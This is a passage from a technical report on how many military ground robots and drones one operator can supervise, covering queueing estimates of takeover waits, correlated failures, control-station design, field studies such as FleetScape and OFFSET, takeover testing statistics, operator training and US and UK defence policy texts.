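A vehicle may wait because the operator is busy with another one, needs time to get oriented, or hasn't noticed that it needs help. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation of unmanned aircraft, including these delays cut the predicted number of vehicles one operator could control by up to 67%, and unnoticed problems caused most of the delay. In the example, an average wait of 1.5 minutes would lower the fan-out from 11 to 6.7. But the wait grows with the number of vehicles, so a unit has to model the queue to estimate it.

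### A queue for one operator

Suppose the 20 minutes of self-driving and the 2 minutes of takeover are averages, and the actual times are exponentially distributed, so many are short and a few are very long. Suppose also that the vehicles send requests independently and the operator answers them in order of arrival.

With five vehicles, the first step is to compare how often none, one, two or more of them need the operator. If the figure for none is 1, the figure for one is 5 × 2/20 = 0.5, because any of the five can send a request. The figure for two is 0.5 × 4 × 2/20 = 0.2, since only four are still driving themselves, and the next three are 0.06, 0.012 and 0.0012. They add up to 1.773, so the operator is free 1 ÷ 1.773 = 56% of the time and driving the other 44%. The mean wait follows from that:

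mean wait = vehicles × takeover time ÷ share of time the operator is driving − self-driving time − takeover time

For five vehicles this is 5 × 2 ÷ 0.436 − 20 − 2 = 0.93 minutes, or 56 seconds. The table gives the results for other cases.

| Vehicles | Time the operator spends driving | Requests that have to wait | Mean wait over all requests | Vehicles waiting at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
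| 3 | 27% | 18% | 24 s | 0.05 |
| 5 | 44% | 35% | 56 s | 0.2 |
| 10 | 79% | 73% | 3.5 min | 1.4 |
| 10, with half as many requests | 46% | 42% | 77 s | 0.3 |
| 10, with takeovers half as long | 46% | 42% | 39 s | 0.3 |
| 15 | 96% | 94% | 9.1 min | 4.4 |

With five vehicles, about two-thirds of requests get an immediate answer, and the rest wait 2.6 minutes on average. The robot in the running example can creep for only 15 seconds before it has to stop, so nearly every robot that joins the queue stops before it gets an answer.

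Going from 10 to 15 vehicles keeps only two more moving, because the other three lengthen the queue. With these waits, Cummings and Mitchell's formula gives a fan-out of six or seven, well below the 11 from the simpler formula.

The waits also make robots more likely to be destroyed. An 83-minute supply run involves about four takeovers. With ten vehicles per operator, each robot waits for about 14 minutes of the trip. Under the earlier assumptions about drone attacks, that raises its chance of destruction from 30% to between 34% and 41%. With five vehicles per operator, it waits less than 4 minutes, and the chance is 31% to 33%.

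Halving the number of requests from ten vehicles cuts the wait from 3.5 minutes to 77 seconds. Halving the length of each takeover cuts it further, because a vehicle also waits less time for the operator to finish with the one before it. The "continue" button for false warnings may therefore reduce waiting as much as a better reliability monitor would. Handing control back promptly also shortens takeovers.

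All this depends on made-up averages. Real takeovers probably take a little longer when an operator keeps switching between vehicles. The assumption that the vehicles fail independently is a bigger weakness.

### When several vehicles fail together

Five robots with the same obstacle-recognition model are driving along a valley when smoke drifts across it, and within a few seconds the model becomes unreliable in all five. If the operator takes over the robots one at a time, for two minutes each, they wait 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes. The average wait is 4 minutes, over four times as long as when failures are independent. The takeovers would probably also take longer than usual, because the smoke hides the ground from the operator too.

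Snow or new camouflage can have the same effect as smoke, and so can a faulty software update, even in perfect weather. The nuclear industry has long dealt with this problem. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites work on digital control systems in nuclear plants that identifies software faults shared by every identical copy as the main concern about simultaneous failures. The established defence is design diversity, or using systems that work in different ways. Grosvenor and colleagues work for a company that sells software built around independent checks, but the point about identical copies doesn't depend on their product.

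For robots, diversity could mean giving some vehicles a different sensor or a model trained on different data. An army then has to maintain two models, and one may perform worse than the other in ordinary conditions. Updating only some of the vehicles at first takes less work, and it keeps a bad update from stopping the whole fleet at once.

Staggering the vehicles also helps if the difficulty is at a particular place. At 4 m/s, robots 500 metres apart reach a smoky hollow about two minutes after one another, so on average the operator finishes with one as the next arrives. Longer gaps leave time for slow takeovers. The fifth robot still loses about 8 minutes, but it waits at the start of the route, perhaps under cover. The later robots can also use the record of the first robot's takeover. Staggering doesn't help when smoke covers the whole route.

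When several robots fail together anyway, the operator's first command should perhaps go to all of them. Ordering five robots to retrace their tracks to the last covered spot takes seconds, and the operator can then bring them through one at a time. A single order also helps because the operator may be badly prepared for the rush. Hooey, Kaber and colleagues (2017), in the NASA report *The Underpinnings of Workload in Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, point out that moving between very low and very high workload can cause temporary spikes. An operator who gets five requests at once after 20 minutes with nothing to do is an example.

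### Choosing which vehicle to help first

Answering requests in order of arrival is simple and looks fair, but it doesn't account for how much damage a delay could do to each vehicle. A boat drifting towards rocks may have 90 seconds left, while a robot stopped under trees can wait much longer.

A sensible ranking puts the vehicle with the least time left at the top, as long as a prompt answer can still prevent serious harm. A robot that will hit something in one second shouldn't displace the others, because only its holding behaviour can help.

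For vehicles that have already stopped, what matters is the cost of each further minute and how long the takeover will probably take. Suppose Robot 1 is carrying a wounded soldier on an open road and needs four minutes of driving. Robot 2 is carrying water and needs someone to look at a shadow for ten seconds and press "continue". If each minute of waiting is five times as bad for Robot 1, the station can divide that cost by the minutes needed:

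- Robot 1: 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25
- Robot 2: 1 ÷ 0.17 = 6

The operator should take over Robot 2 first, even though its cargo matters less, because that takeover needs only ten seconds and Robot 1's needs four minutes. The station has to estimate these times, and an estimate may be too short if an apparent shadow turns out to be a real hole. The station should also raise a vehicle's priority score as it waits, or a low-ranked robot could be left in the queue all night.

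It is harder to decide whether a new request should interrupt a takeover. The operator would have to stop the first robot, perhaps halfway round a crater, and later work out its surroundings again. Interrupting makes sense mainly when the new request has a short deadline and the first robot can stop somewhere reasonably safe.

Researchers have proposed several ways to automate these choices. *Respect Your Emotion* (2019) orders the queue by how quickly the benefit of human help shrinks for each robot while it waits. Comparing every possible order soon becomes impractical, since five waiting robots have 120 orders and ten have 3.6 million.

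In 2022, Dahiya and colleagues described a way to avoid this problem. Under certain conditions, a program can calculate one number for each robot from that robot's state alone and send operators to the robots with the highest numbers. Each additional robot then requires only one more calculation. In their simulations, the results were close to the best possible.

Swamy and colleagues (2020) instead learned the ranking from people. Their program recorded which robot a user chose to help when there were only a few, then used those choices to pick robots in a fleet too large for the user to follow. This avoids having to assign a numerical value to a wounded soldier, but the program also copies the user's bad habits. *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) belongs to related work in which a fleet learns from its supervisors' interventions and so should need fewer of them later.

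A robot may also do better by not joining the queue. In *Cooperative Queuing Policies for Effective Human-Multi-Robot Interaction* (2018), robots learn when to request the operator and when to carry on without help, which reduces the time the whole team stands idle. On the front line, the station could send each waiting robot an estimate of its wait. A robot with a 20-second wait would stay where it is, while one with a six-minute wait would go back to cover or try a longer route that its software can handle.

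These methods were not designed for a battlefield, where the risk of waiting can change within seconds when a drone appears. The operator should therefore be able to overrule the order. A simple score that the crew can understand may well be better than a slightly more efficient one that they can't.

### Sharing vehicles between operators

Two operators with five vehicles each can work separately, or they can pool their vehicles so that whoever is free answers the next request. In the queue example, working separately gives a mean wait of 56 seconds. Pooling cuts it to 19 seconds because one operator no longer sits idle while the other has a queue.

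The disadvantage is that each operator now has to know ten vehicles and their routes. An operator who has never seen a vehicle's route probably needs longer to understand the vehicle's surroundings. As a compromise, each operator could watch five vehicles and help with the others only when the operator assigned to them is busy.

Pooling also works better if the station monitors how well the operators are coping. *Adaptive Workload Allocation for Multi-human Multi-robot Teams for Independent and Homogeneous Tasks* (2020) describes a system that redistributes work among operators and robots according to their condition and performance, using physiological measurements of the operators. A crew in a dugout could do something simpler, such as giving a tired operator fewer vehicles.

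A standby driver is someone who does other work until the queue gets too long. In the smoky valley, a second driver would cut the longest wait from 8 minutes to 4. The obvious candidate is the crew member who watches for drones, but if that person drives, nobody is watching the sky while five robots are stationary. A unit that relies on a standby driver should decide beforehand who takes over that person's other work.

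One team in a large American swarm programme separated these roles. According to *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), the team settled on five roles over five large field experiments. The swarm operator turned the mission plan into orders for the swarm, while a "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and the condition of individual vehicles. The operator could ask the engineer to investigate an error or to command a single vehicle, which kept one faulty robot from taking up all the operator's attention.

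### A control station for several vehicles

The screen needs an overview that shows at a glance which vehicles are driving themselves, which are waiting and which are under manual control. A ranked queue of alerts belongs next to it, showing how much time each vehicle has left. If five robots send the same warning about smoke, one grouped alert is easier to take in than five separate ones.

One press on an alert should select the vehicle, bring its video to the main screen and start transferring control to the joystick. The alert list shouldn't reorder just as the operator reaches for it, because that could connect the joystick to the wrong vehicle. The station could keep the order fixed while the pointer is over the list and mark any new urgent request separately.

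While the operator drives one vehicle, the others must stay safe without the operator watching them. Each one keeps driving if its obstacle recognition works and starts its holding behaviour if it doesn't.

### FleetScape

In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) built and tested an interface of this kind for drones that inspect buildings. The operator wears a mixed-reality headset, which adds virtual objects to a view of the real room. The display has a three-dimensional miniature of the site in the middle, with the buildings, the drones and their routes. It also has a flat map, a text list of the drones' status and the selected drone's camera view.

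FleetScape has three control modes. In autonomous inspection, the drones choose surfaces and fly by themselves. In semi-autonomous route planning, the operator places points in the miniature and the drone flies to them, avoiding obstacles. In manual control, the operator flies with two thumbsticks, mainly using the camera view.

Only one drone at a time can be under manual control. The others keep flying on their own, resolving conflicts between their routes, returning home when their batteries run low, and holding their position if they lose GPS. The displays show the mode consistently, with a yellow marker for the manually controlled drone in the miniature and on the map, and "Manual" in the status list.

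In an early version, selecting a drone made the miniature automatically centre on it, rotate, zoom in and follow it. This got pilots to the drone quickly, but they complained that they lost track of the wider mission. The final version zooms and centres more gently and puts a marker above the selected drone. A ground-robot station could similarly keep the overview in place while enlarging one robot's video.

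Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, tested the final version in a simulated city centre. Each flew three seven-minute missions, one each with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in varying order. GPS faults forced some drones to stop until the pilot helped. Three times per mission, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the display and asked about the progress of the inspection and the state of the drones. They scored the answers from 0 to 1.

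| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of the drones' status | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |
| Inspection points covered in total | 198 | 382 | 482 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that pilots can supervise 5 to 10 drones and stay aware of the situation. That seems fair for awareness of the mission's progress, but awareness of the drones' status had already fallen sharply at 10. Takeovers depend on status awareness because it includes knowing which drones have stopped and why. With only six pilots the exact scores are uncertain, but five drones is the safer conclusion. One licensed pilot said that in the real world "five will be comfortable, 10 will be pushing it".

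Output per drone may have been lower with 15 drones because some ran out of nearby work, rather than because the pilots were overloaded. The 15 drones covered about nine-tenths of the site's 532 inspection points. Olsen and Goodrich describe this problem with adding robots to a limited task.

With five drones, the pilots had time to improve the routes, but with 15 they mostly left the drones alone and reacted to alerts. One pilot placed the routes before take-off to avoid trouble later. The pilots struggled to select a moving drone in a crowded part of the miniature and had to use the status list instead. This is a good reason to let operators select a vehicle directly from its alert.

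Before the main test, the researchers estimated the fan-out from three trial sessions. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 25 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6 drones. If requests arrived at random, though, ten such drones would wait an average of about 40 seconds, according to the queue formula. A hovering drone can usually wait that long. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper limit, because their simulation had no poor radio links and mistakes would have worse consequences in real flights. They also say their test did not cover emergency or military missions.

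### One hundred robots and one commander

A much larger number comes from OFFSET, a programme in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested swarms of ground robots and drones in mock towns. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can, based on the final field exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

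The swarm commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a miniature of the town. The commander started a prepared mission plan or ordered a task, such as surveying a building, rather than driving the vehicles. The software could choose suitable vehicles and plan their paths. In an Oregon State University account, Adams says that one person could not physically drive that many vehicles, and compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and makes small adjustments.

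The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and noise, and used an existing model for what they could not measure, such as visual workload. They counted 60 or more on a scale of 0 to 100 as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377 (about 3%) showed overload. But overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts, and the longest continuous period lasted over four minutes. An average over hours is little help in judging whether the commander could have handled an urgent request during those minutes.

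The overload happened on 16 November, when the team put 91 real vehicles in the launch area and tried to keep as many as possible moving in front of visitors. Vehicles soon blocked each other. A blocked vehicle first tried to find a way out by itself. If that failed, the commander could give it another destination or "nudge" it, which moved it a set distance before it planned a new path.

Giving orders to clear these blockages and send out more vehicles overloaded the commander in the first five minutes. The shift's highest estimate, 70, came a little later, while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked and whether those coming back had finished their work or been disabled by a simulated enemy. In the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates were above the threshold, compared with 5% after the visitors had left. The commander also reported high stress, which can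 raise heart rate and breathing rate, so the visitors' presence may explain part of the difference.

The next day's longest overload happened while the commander was trying to send orders to simulated vehicles and the radio network kept failing.

The other commander felt "red lined" when the software couldn't be trusted to choose the vehicles. In one case, real and virtual drones were mixed in the launch area, and the commander had to pick out only the virtual ones by hand. A mistake could have launched a real drone near the safety crew.

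There are also reasons to be cautious about the number 100. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for hours every week. Other people watched the vehicles in the field, changed batteries and managed the computers. Many of the vehicles were virtual and could not become blocked, so a fully real swarm of the same size would have needed more help. On most days there were only about ten real ground robots, and they drove in a town whose roads and obstacles were already on the software's map.

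In the last shift, both commanders worked together, each taking one side of the town. The researchers measured only one of them, who was never overloaded, although the team had 140 real vehicles in the launch area, more than in any other shift. This fits the idea of dividing vehicles by area, but the network failed repeatedly that day, leaving long periods with little to command.

### Why the two limits differ

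Ordering 20 drones to survey a building takes about as much effort as ordering two, as long as the software divides up the work. The commander's workload then depends mainly on the number of groups and orders. But an operator who takes over by joystick can steer only one vehicle at a time, using its video of the ground around it, so the workload grows with every vehicle that needs help.

If 100 vehicles each needed a two-minute takeover after every 20 minutes of self-driving, they would keep about nine operators driving continuously. A single operator could cover all 100 while driving 44% of the time, as with five vehicles in the queue example, only if each vehicle needed a takeover about once every seven and a half hours. OFFSET could work with one commander because a blocked vehicle could usually wait, return to the launch area or drop out of the mission. An army may accept those outcomes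 for a cheap scouting drone, but it is unlikely to accept them for a robot carrying a wounded soldier.

A unit should therefore plan around both the number of vehicles a commander can give tasks to and the number of takeovers the available drivers can handle at a busy moment. The smaller number limits the fleet, unless the unit is willing to abandon vehicles that get stuck.

### Ratios at the front

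Reliable figures for how many vehicles each operator handles in combat in 2026 are hard to find. In November, Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, reported on an attack by 28 ground robots, but we can't tell from the number of robots alone whether 28 people drove them or five. As late as 2017, Hooey and colleagues wrote that a single unmanned vehicle, such as the Predator aircraft, typically needed several operators.

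The Lava regiment's figures allow a rough estimate of fan-out, assuming its robots drive themselves at 4 m/s and an operator drives them at 2 m/s. On the showcase route, with 1.4 of 20 kilometres driven by hand, the operator would be driving for about 12 of 89 minutes, which gives a fan-out of 7.6. If the commander's later figure of 20 to 30% means the share of a typical route that the software can drive, the operator would be driving for more than 80% of the time. The fan-out would then be between 1.1 and 1.2, so in practice each robot would still need its own driver.

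## Testing takeovers and training operators

A single successful drive, such as the Lava regiment's showcase run, proves little. An assessor needs to see many takeovers, and waiting for real failures takes too long. In the base-rate example, recognition failed 20 times in five supply runs, so seeing 300 failures would take 75 runs and more than 100 hours of driving. The assessor has to cause most failures deliberately, starting in conditions where a mistake does no damage.

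### Recorded sensor data

Testing can begin without an operator. Engineers run recordings from earlier drives through the obstacle-recognition model and its reliability monitor on the same type of computer the robot uses. For each failure, they note when it first became detectable, when the monitor warned, and when braking would have been too late to help. These times show how long there was to respond to each failure and how many failures would leave an operator no realistic chance of responding in time.

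The recordings should come from routes that the engineers didn't use to train the model or set its thresholds. Holding back single frames isn't enough, because at 4 m/s, two frames a tenth of a second apart show almost the same ground. A model trained on one will score better on the other than it would on a new route.

Engineers can also add mud, glare or missing frames to the recordings. But a recording can't show how a takeover ends, because it follows the path of the original drive regardless of what the software or an operator would do.

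### Simulation

A simulator adds the operator and the real control station to the test, and lets a bad takeover end in a simulated crash. The simulated link delay should come from logs of real missions, including the jumps and dropouts, because people cope better with a steady delay than with a varying one.

The simulator can create a silent failure by deleting a crater from the software's map but leaving it in the operator's video. The robot then drives straight at the crater without an alert. Hiding the crater under netting in the video as well tests whether the operator can recognise it. The assessor should score these cases separately, since a better display might help with the visible crater but probably not with the hidden one.

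To test failures in several vehicles at once, the assessor can send smoke across the paths of five robots and follow all five until they are moving again. To check whether the operator steers the wrong robot, the assessor can have two robots with similar video request a takeover one second apart. The assessor should also make one robot fail without sending an alert while the operator is driving another. Most operators will miss this failure, so the test shows how much damage the robot's other safeguards prevent.

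A ditch may be easier to see in a simulator than through a dirty lens in the field, and nobody in a simulator is in danger. Simulation is therefore better for comparing two designs than for predicting how many robots a unit will lose.

### Closed-course driving

Tests on a closed course include the robot's actual braking, track slip and radio performance. Foam blocks and shallow trenches can stand in for dangerous obstacles. The test crew causes failures by covering a lens, deleting an obstacle from the map or increasing the communication delay.

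An emergency stop protects people and the robot, but if a safety driver uses it early, nobody knows whether the operator would have acted in time. The robot in the running example needs 4 metres to brake from 4 m/s, and it travels another 1.2 metres while the operator's command is on its way. An operator who hasn't braked by 5.2 metres from the obstacle is therefore too late. A program on the robot could brake automatically at that point and record a missed takeover. The robot would still stop about a metre short of the obstacle, whereas a safety driver who waited that long would have only 0.3 seconds to react.

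The most worrying closed-course result comes from a study of cars, *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), in which Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable self-driving system on a test track for about 30 minutes. The system then failed to react to a stationary car or a large bag in its path. Although the researchers had explained the system's limits, 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object, some apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. Eye-tracking data showing that an operator is looking at the video is therefore weak evidence that the operator would take over.

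### Field trials

The field trial should use ordinary operators, including recently trained ones, rather than the developers, who know the software's quirks. The operators should work full shifts, by day and at night, while answering radio traffic and watching for drones. Another team can jam the link and camouflage obstacles. To measure the effect of fatigue, the assessor should introduce equally difficult failures early and late in the shift.

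The mix of true and false warnings also has to be realistic. The most sensitive monitor in the earlier example gave about ten false warnings for every true one. If half the warnings in a trial are true, operators learn to trust them and will probably respond faster than they would at the front.

Some trials should include failures in several robots at once, with the standby driver doing their usual other work until the call comes.

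### What to measure

The assessor has to define success before the first drive, or it becomes tempting to excuse awkward results afterwards.

| Measure | What to record | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers within the time budget | Share of necessary takeovers in which a correct command reached the vehicle in time | Leaving out operators who never responded |
| Time to the first correct command | Time from the first detectable sign of failure to a command that would avoid harm | Stopping the clock when the operator touches the joystick |
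| Smallest distance to the obstacle | Closest approach of any part of the vehicle, and the speed of any impact | Reporting only an average, which hides collisions |
| Missed takeovers | Failures that needed an operator but got no command | Counting only failures that set off an alert |
| Needless takeovers | Takeovers where the software would have coped | Judging without replaying what the software would have done |
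| Wrong-vehicle commands | Commands to a vehicle the operator didn't mean to steer | Relying on logs, which don't record what the operator meant |
| Situation awareness | Share of questions answered correctly during a pause | Pausing just before failures, which gives them away |

Suppose the robot is driving at 4 m/s when a failure becomes detectable 20 metres before a crater. The operator grips the joystick 2.5 seconds later but hesitates and does not brake until 3.9 seconds. The command reaches the robot at 4.2 seconds, but the robot had to start braking by 4 seconds to stop in time, so it reaches the crater at about 1.8 m/s. A test that timed only the first touch would record 2.5 seconds, well within the 4-second limit.

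Mica Endsley devised the pause method, which FleetScape's developers also used, and called it the situation awareness global assessment technique. The pauses should come at random moments, and the operator should answer questions at each one, such as which robot is nearest an obstacle, whether it can get past, and what it will do if nobody intervenes. Response times should be measured on other drives without pauses, because a pause gives the operator time to think.

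### How many takeovers are enough

Suppose operators complete 300 takeovers without a failure. The true failure rate could still be above zero. If it is *p*, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. Setting that equal to 5% gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The result is therefore consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 1% at 95% confidence. If no takeovers fail, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of takeovers. The limit is about 10% after 30 successes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000. If one takeover fails, the assessor needs 473 takeovers in total to support the 1% limit.

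With four takeovers per supply run, a 1% failure rate per takeover means that about one run in 25 includes a failed takeover, rising to about one in three at a 10% failure rate.

This calculation assumes that the takeovers are independent. If ten operators each do thirty, that assumption fails because a slow operator tends to be slow every time. A common correction divides the number of takeovers by 1 + (takeovers per operator − 1) × correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, the 300 takeovers count as about 77 independent ones, and the limit rises to 3.8%. If 100 operators do three each, they count as 250, and the limit is 1.2%. Adding operators therefore lowers the limit more than adding repetitions per operator.

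Testers also need to count takeovers separately for each kind of recognition failure. If 280 of the 300 takeovers followed an alert and 20 followed a silent failure, those 20 alone, even if all succeeded, are consistent with a takeover failure rate of up to 14%.

### Why announced tests flatter the result

An operator who knows a failure is coming watches the road, keeps a hand on the joystick and has already decided what to do. Marc Green's review of braking studies, *"How Long Does It Take to Stop?"* (2000), estimates that drivers take about 0.7 seconds to respond when they expect to brake and 1.5 seconds when something surprises them. The extra 0.8 seconds would use up more than a quarter of the 2.9 seconds the robot's operator has.

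Surprise can make responses worse as well as slower. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on three emergencies that they practised regularly. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when the emergencies were presented as in training, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when the emergencies were unexpected.

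Practice before a test has a similar effect. Andersson and Othman gave each participant two practice requests because earlier studies had found that response times fall after the first and second requests. Practice makes sense when comparing displays because it removes differences caused by unfamiliarity. But an assessor who wants to know how operators handle their first failure in weeks needs to keep the first response and report it separately.

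A fairer test tells operators that failures may happen sometime during the week, without saying when or what kind. Many drives should have none. The test crew must also avoid hinting that a failure is coming, for example by gathering round the screen a minute beforehand. Such tests need many operators because each can be completely surprised only once. If 30 operators all succeed at their first takeover, the assessor can rule out only rates of missed takeovers above about 10%. That result may still be more informative than 300 successful takeovers by people who were waiting for the alert.

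### Practising rare failures

The early improvement that distorts tests is useful in training, so every operator should do several takeovers before a real mission. Car drivers were one second faster by their second takeover, but some of that gain probably came from expecting another request, and that part will fade during a night with few requests.

Letting trainees experience automation failures seems to work better than only warning them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained 24 people to manage a simulated process plant with a program that diagnosed faults. Those who had seen the program make mistakes during training later checked its advice more thoroughly than those who had only received a warning. They still didn't check everything, and the study didn't involve driving.

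Training should also vary the failures operators face. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues had ten pilots practise problems in a predictable form and ten others practise varied problems without knowing which would come next. The second group did better in a later surprise test. Robot operators could face a trench without an alert one day and a false alarm over a bush the next. An operator who has practised only alerts that end in braking may brake when "continue" would be right.

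### Keeping manual skill

When software usually drives, operators lose some skills more than others. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur and colleagues, 1998), a meta-analysis covering many kinds of task, found that after more than a year without practice, people performed 1.4 standard deviations worse than just after training. The average person was then worse than about 92% of newly trained people. Performance declined more on mental tasks than on physical ones.

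Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments.

If this holds for ground robots, an hour of steering round cones trains the skill that fades least. Operators need more practice at taking over mid-drive, working out where the robot is and deciding whether a dark patch is a hole. A short simulator session can repeat this exercise many times. Each time, the screen comes on with the robot already moving, and the operator has a few seconds to decide whether to brake, steer or select "continue".

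Loss of skill is probably a minor problem for Ukrainian crews in late 2026. If the software can drive only 20 to 30% of a typical route, crews get plenty of practice driving the rest. The problem would become serious if the software could drive close to 93% of routes everywhere, and a unit should schedule manual drives before that happens. It could hold them on a training ground, so that practice doesn't expose a loaded robot to drones for longer.

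### Trust that matches the software

Trust is calibrated when an operator relies on the software where it works and watches it closely where it doesn't. Operators who trust it too much miss failures, and those who trust it too little take over needlessly.

What people hear about an automated system beforehand can affect how quickly they take over from it. In *Introduction Matters* (2018), Körber, Baseler and Bengler gave 40 people in a driving simulator either a reassuring or a cautious introduction to the same self-driving car. In a critical situation, the reassured group took over more than a second later on average. Six of them hit the obstacle, compared with none in the other group. A manufacturer's demonstration of a perfect drive may therefore be a poor way to start an operator's training.

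An instructor can measure an operator's calibration with recorded drives. Each video stops before a difficult place, and the operator estimates the chance that the software will cope. If the operator is well calibrated, the software will cope in about 45 of 50 clips rated at 90%. If it copes in only 30, the operator trusts it too much in that kind of terrain. The crew should repeat the exercise after a software update, because their expectations come from the old version.

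Predictable reliability can make people stop checking automation. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had people do two manual tasks while automation watched for engine faults. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people caught 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% when its reliability kept changing. Training drives should therefore alternate stretches where the software does well with stretches where it does badly.

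### What official texts require

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also called Directive 3000.09, is the best-known American policy in this area. It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems, including armed vehicles that people operate remotely. It excludes unarmed vehicles, however autonomous their driving, so it doesn't apply to most supply robots unless the army fits them with guns.

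For the systems it covers, the interface must clearly show which actions belong to the operator and which to the system, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These rules are about decisions to use force, but they would suit a takeover display just as well.

Tests must be realistic and include an enemy who adapts. After software changes, further tests must check that critical safety features still work. The military services must certify that operators have been trained, and regularly review the training so that operators understand the limits of the system's autonomy. When the military need is urgent, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review that some weapons require, but this waiver does not cover the directive's separate testing section.

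None of this sets a maximum takeover time, a failure rate or a minimum number of trials. The Department of Defense instead makes a senior official responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Two projects could therefore satisfy the general wording with very different tests.

The January 2023 edition may also be about to change. It was still the latest in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, says a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days, or by early September. The update was still pending in late July, when the law and policy site Just Security published *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. It is unclear whether the department has issued it since, so an assessor should check before relying on the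 2023 wording.

In October, Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that a congressional watchdog had found that Pentagon projects did not always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines. An assessor should therefore ask for test logs as well as a statement of compliance.

MIL-STD-1472, the American military standard for human engineering, applies to equipment in general, so it is more useful for an unarmed robot's control station. Intertek Inform's catalogue entry *Human Engineering* (2020) lists Revision H, of September 2020, as current. The standard sets many measurable design limits, such as dimensions for controls and displays.

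Revision G, the previous edition, set maximum response times for real-time systems and required a message to the user whenever the computer would take more than one second, according to PPI's *MIL STD- Design Criteria Standard, Human Engineering* (2012). If link delay counts towards that second, the running example's round trip of 0.6 seconds would need no message, but a jammed link with a delay of 1.5 seconds would. An assessor should take the current values from Revision H. Meeting a limit on the computer's response time doesn't show whether a person can understand the scene in time.

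The standard's general rules are harder to test. An older version in PPI's *MIL STD- Human Engineering* requires that workload and time pressure stay within operators' capabilities, and that controls for common functions be uniform across equipment. The assessor can check by inspection whether controls are uniform, which would have been useful for the Predator's two-purpose lever. Checking whether the time pressure is acceptable requires trials with the actual operators.

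Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, has a wider scope than the American directive because it covers AI across British defence, including in unarmed vehicles. Part 1, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, calls for clear human responsibility, attention to how people and AI work together, and testing throughout a system's life. It doesn't set a general time limit or pass rate for takeovers, so each project has to justify its own.

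A project could state its limit as "At 4 m/s, with 20 metres of warning, a correct command reaches the robot within 4 seconds in at least 99% of takeovers, at 95% confidence." If response times followed the earlier made-up spread, which averages 5 seconds, only about one takeover in nine would be fast enough. The project would then have to slow the robot to about 1.5 m/s or let it brake by itself.
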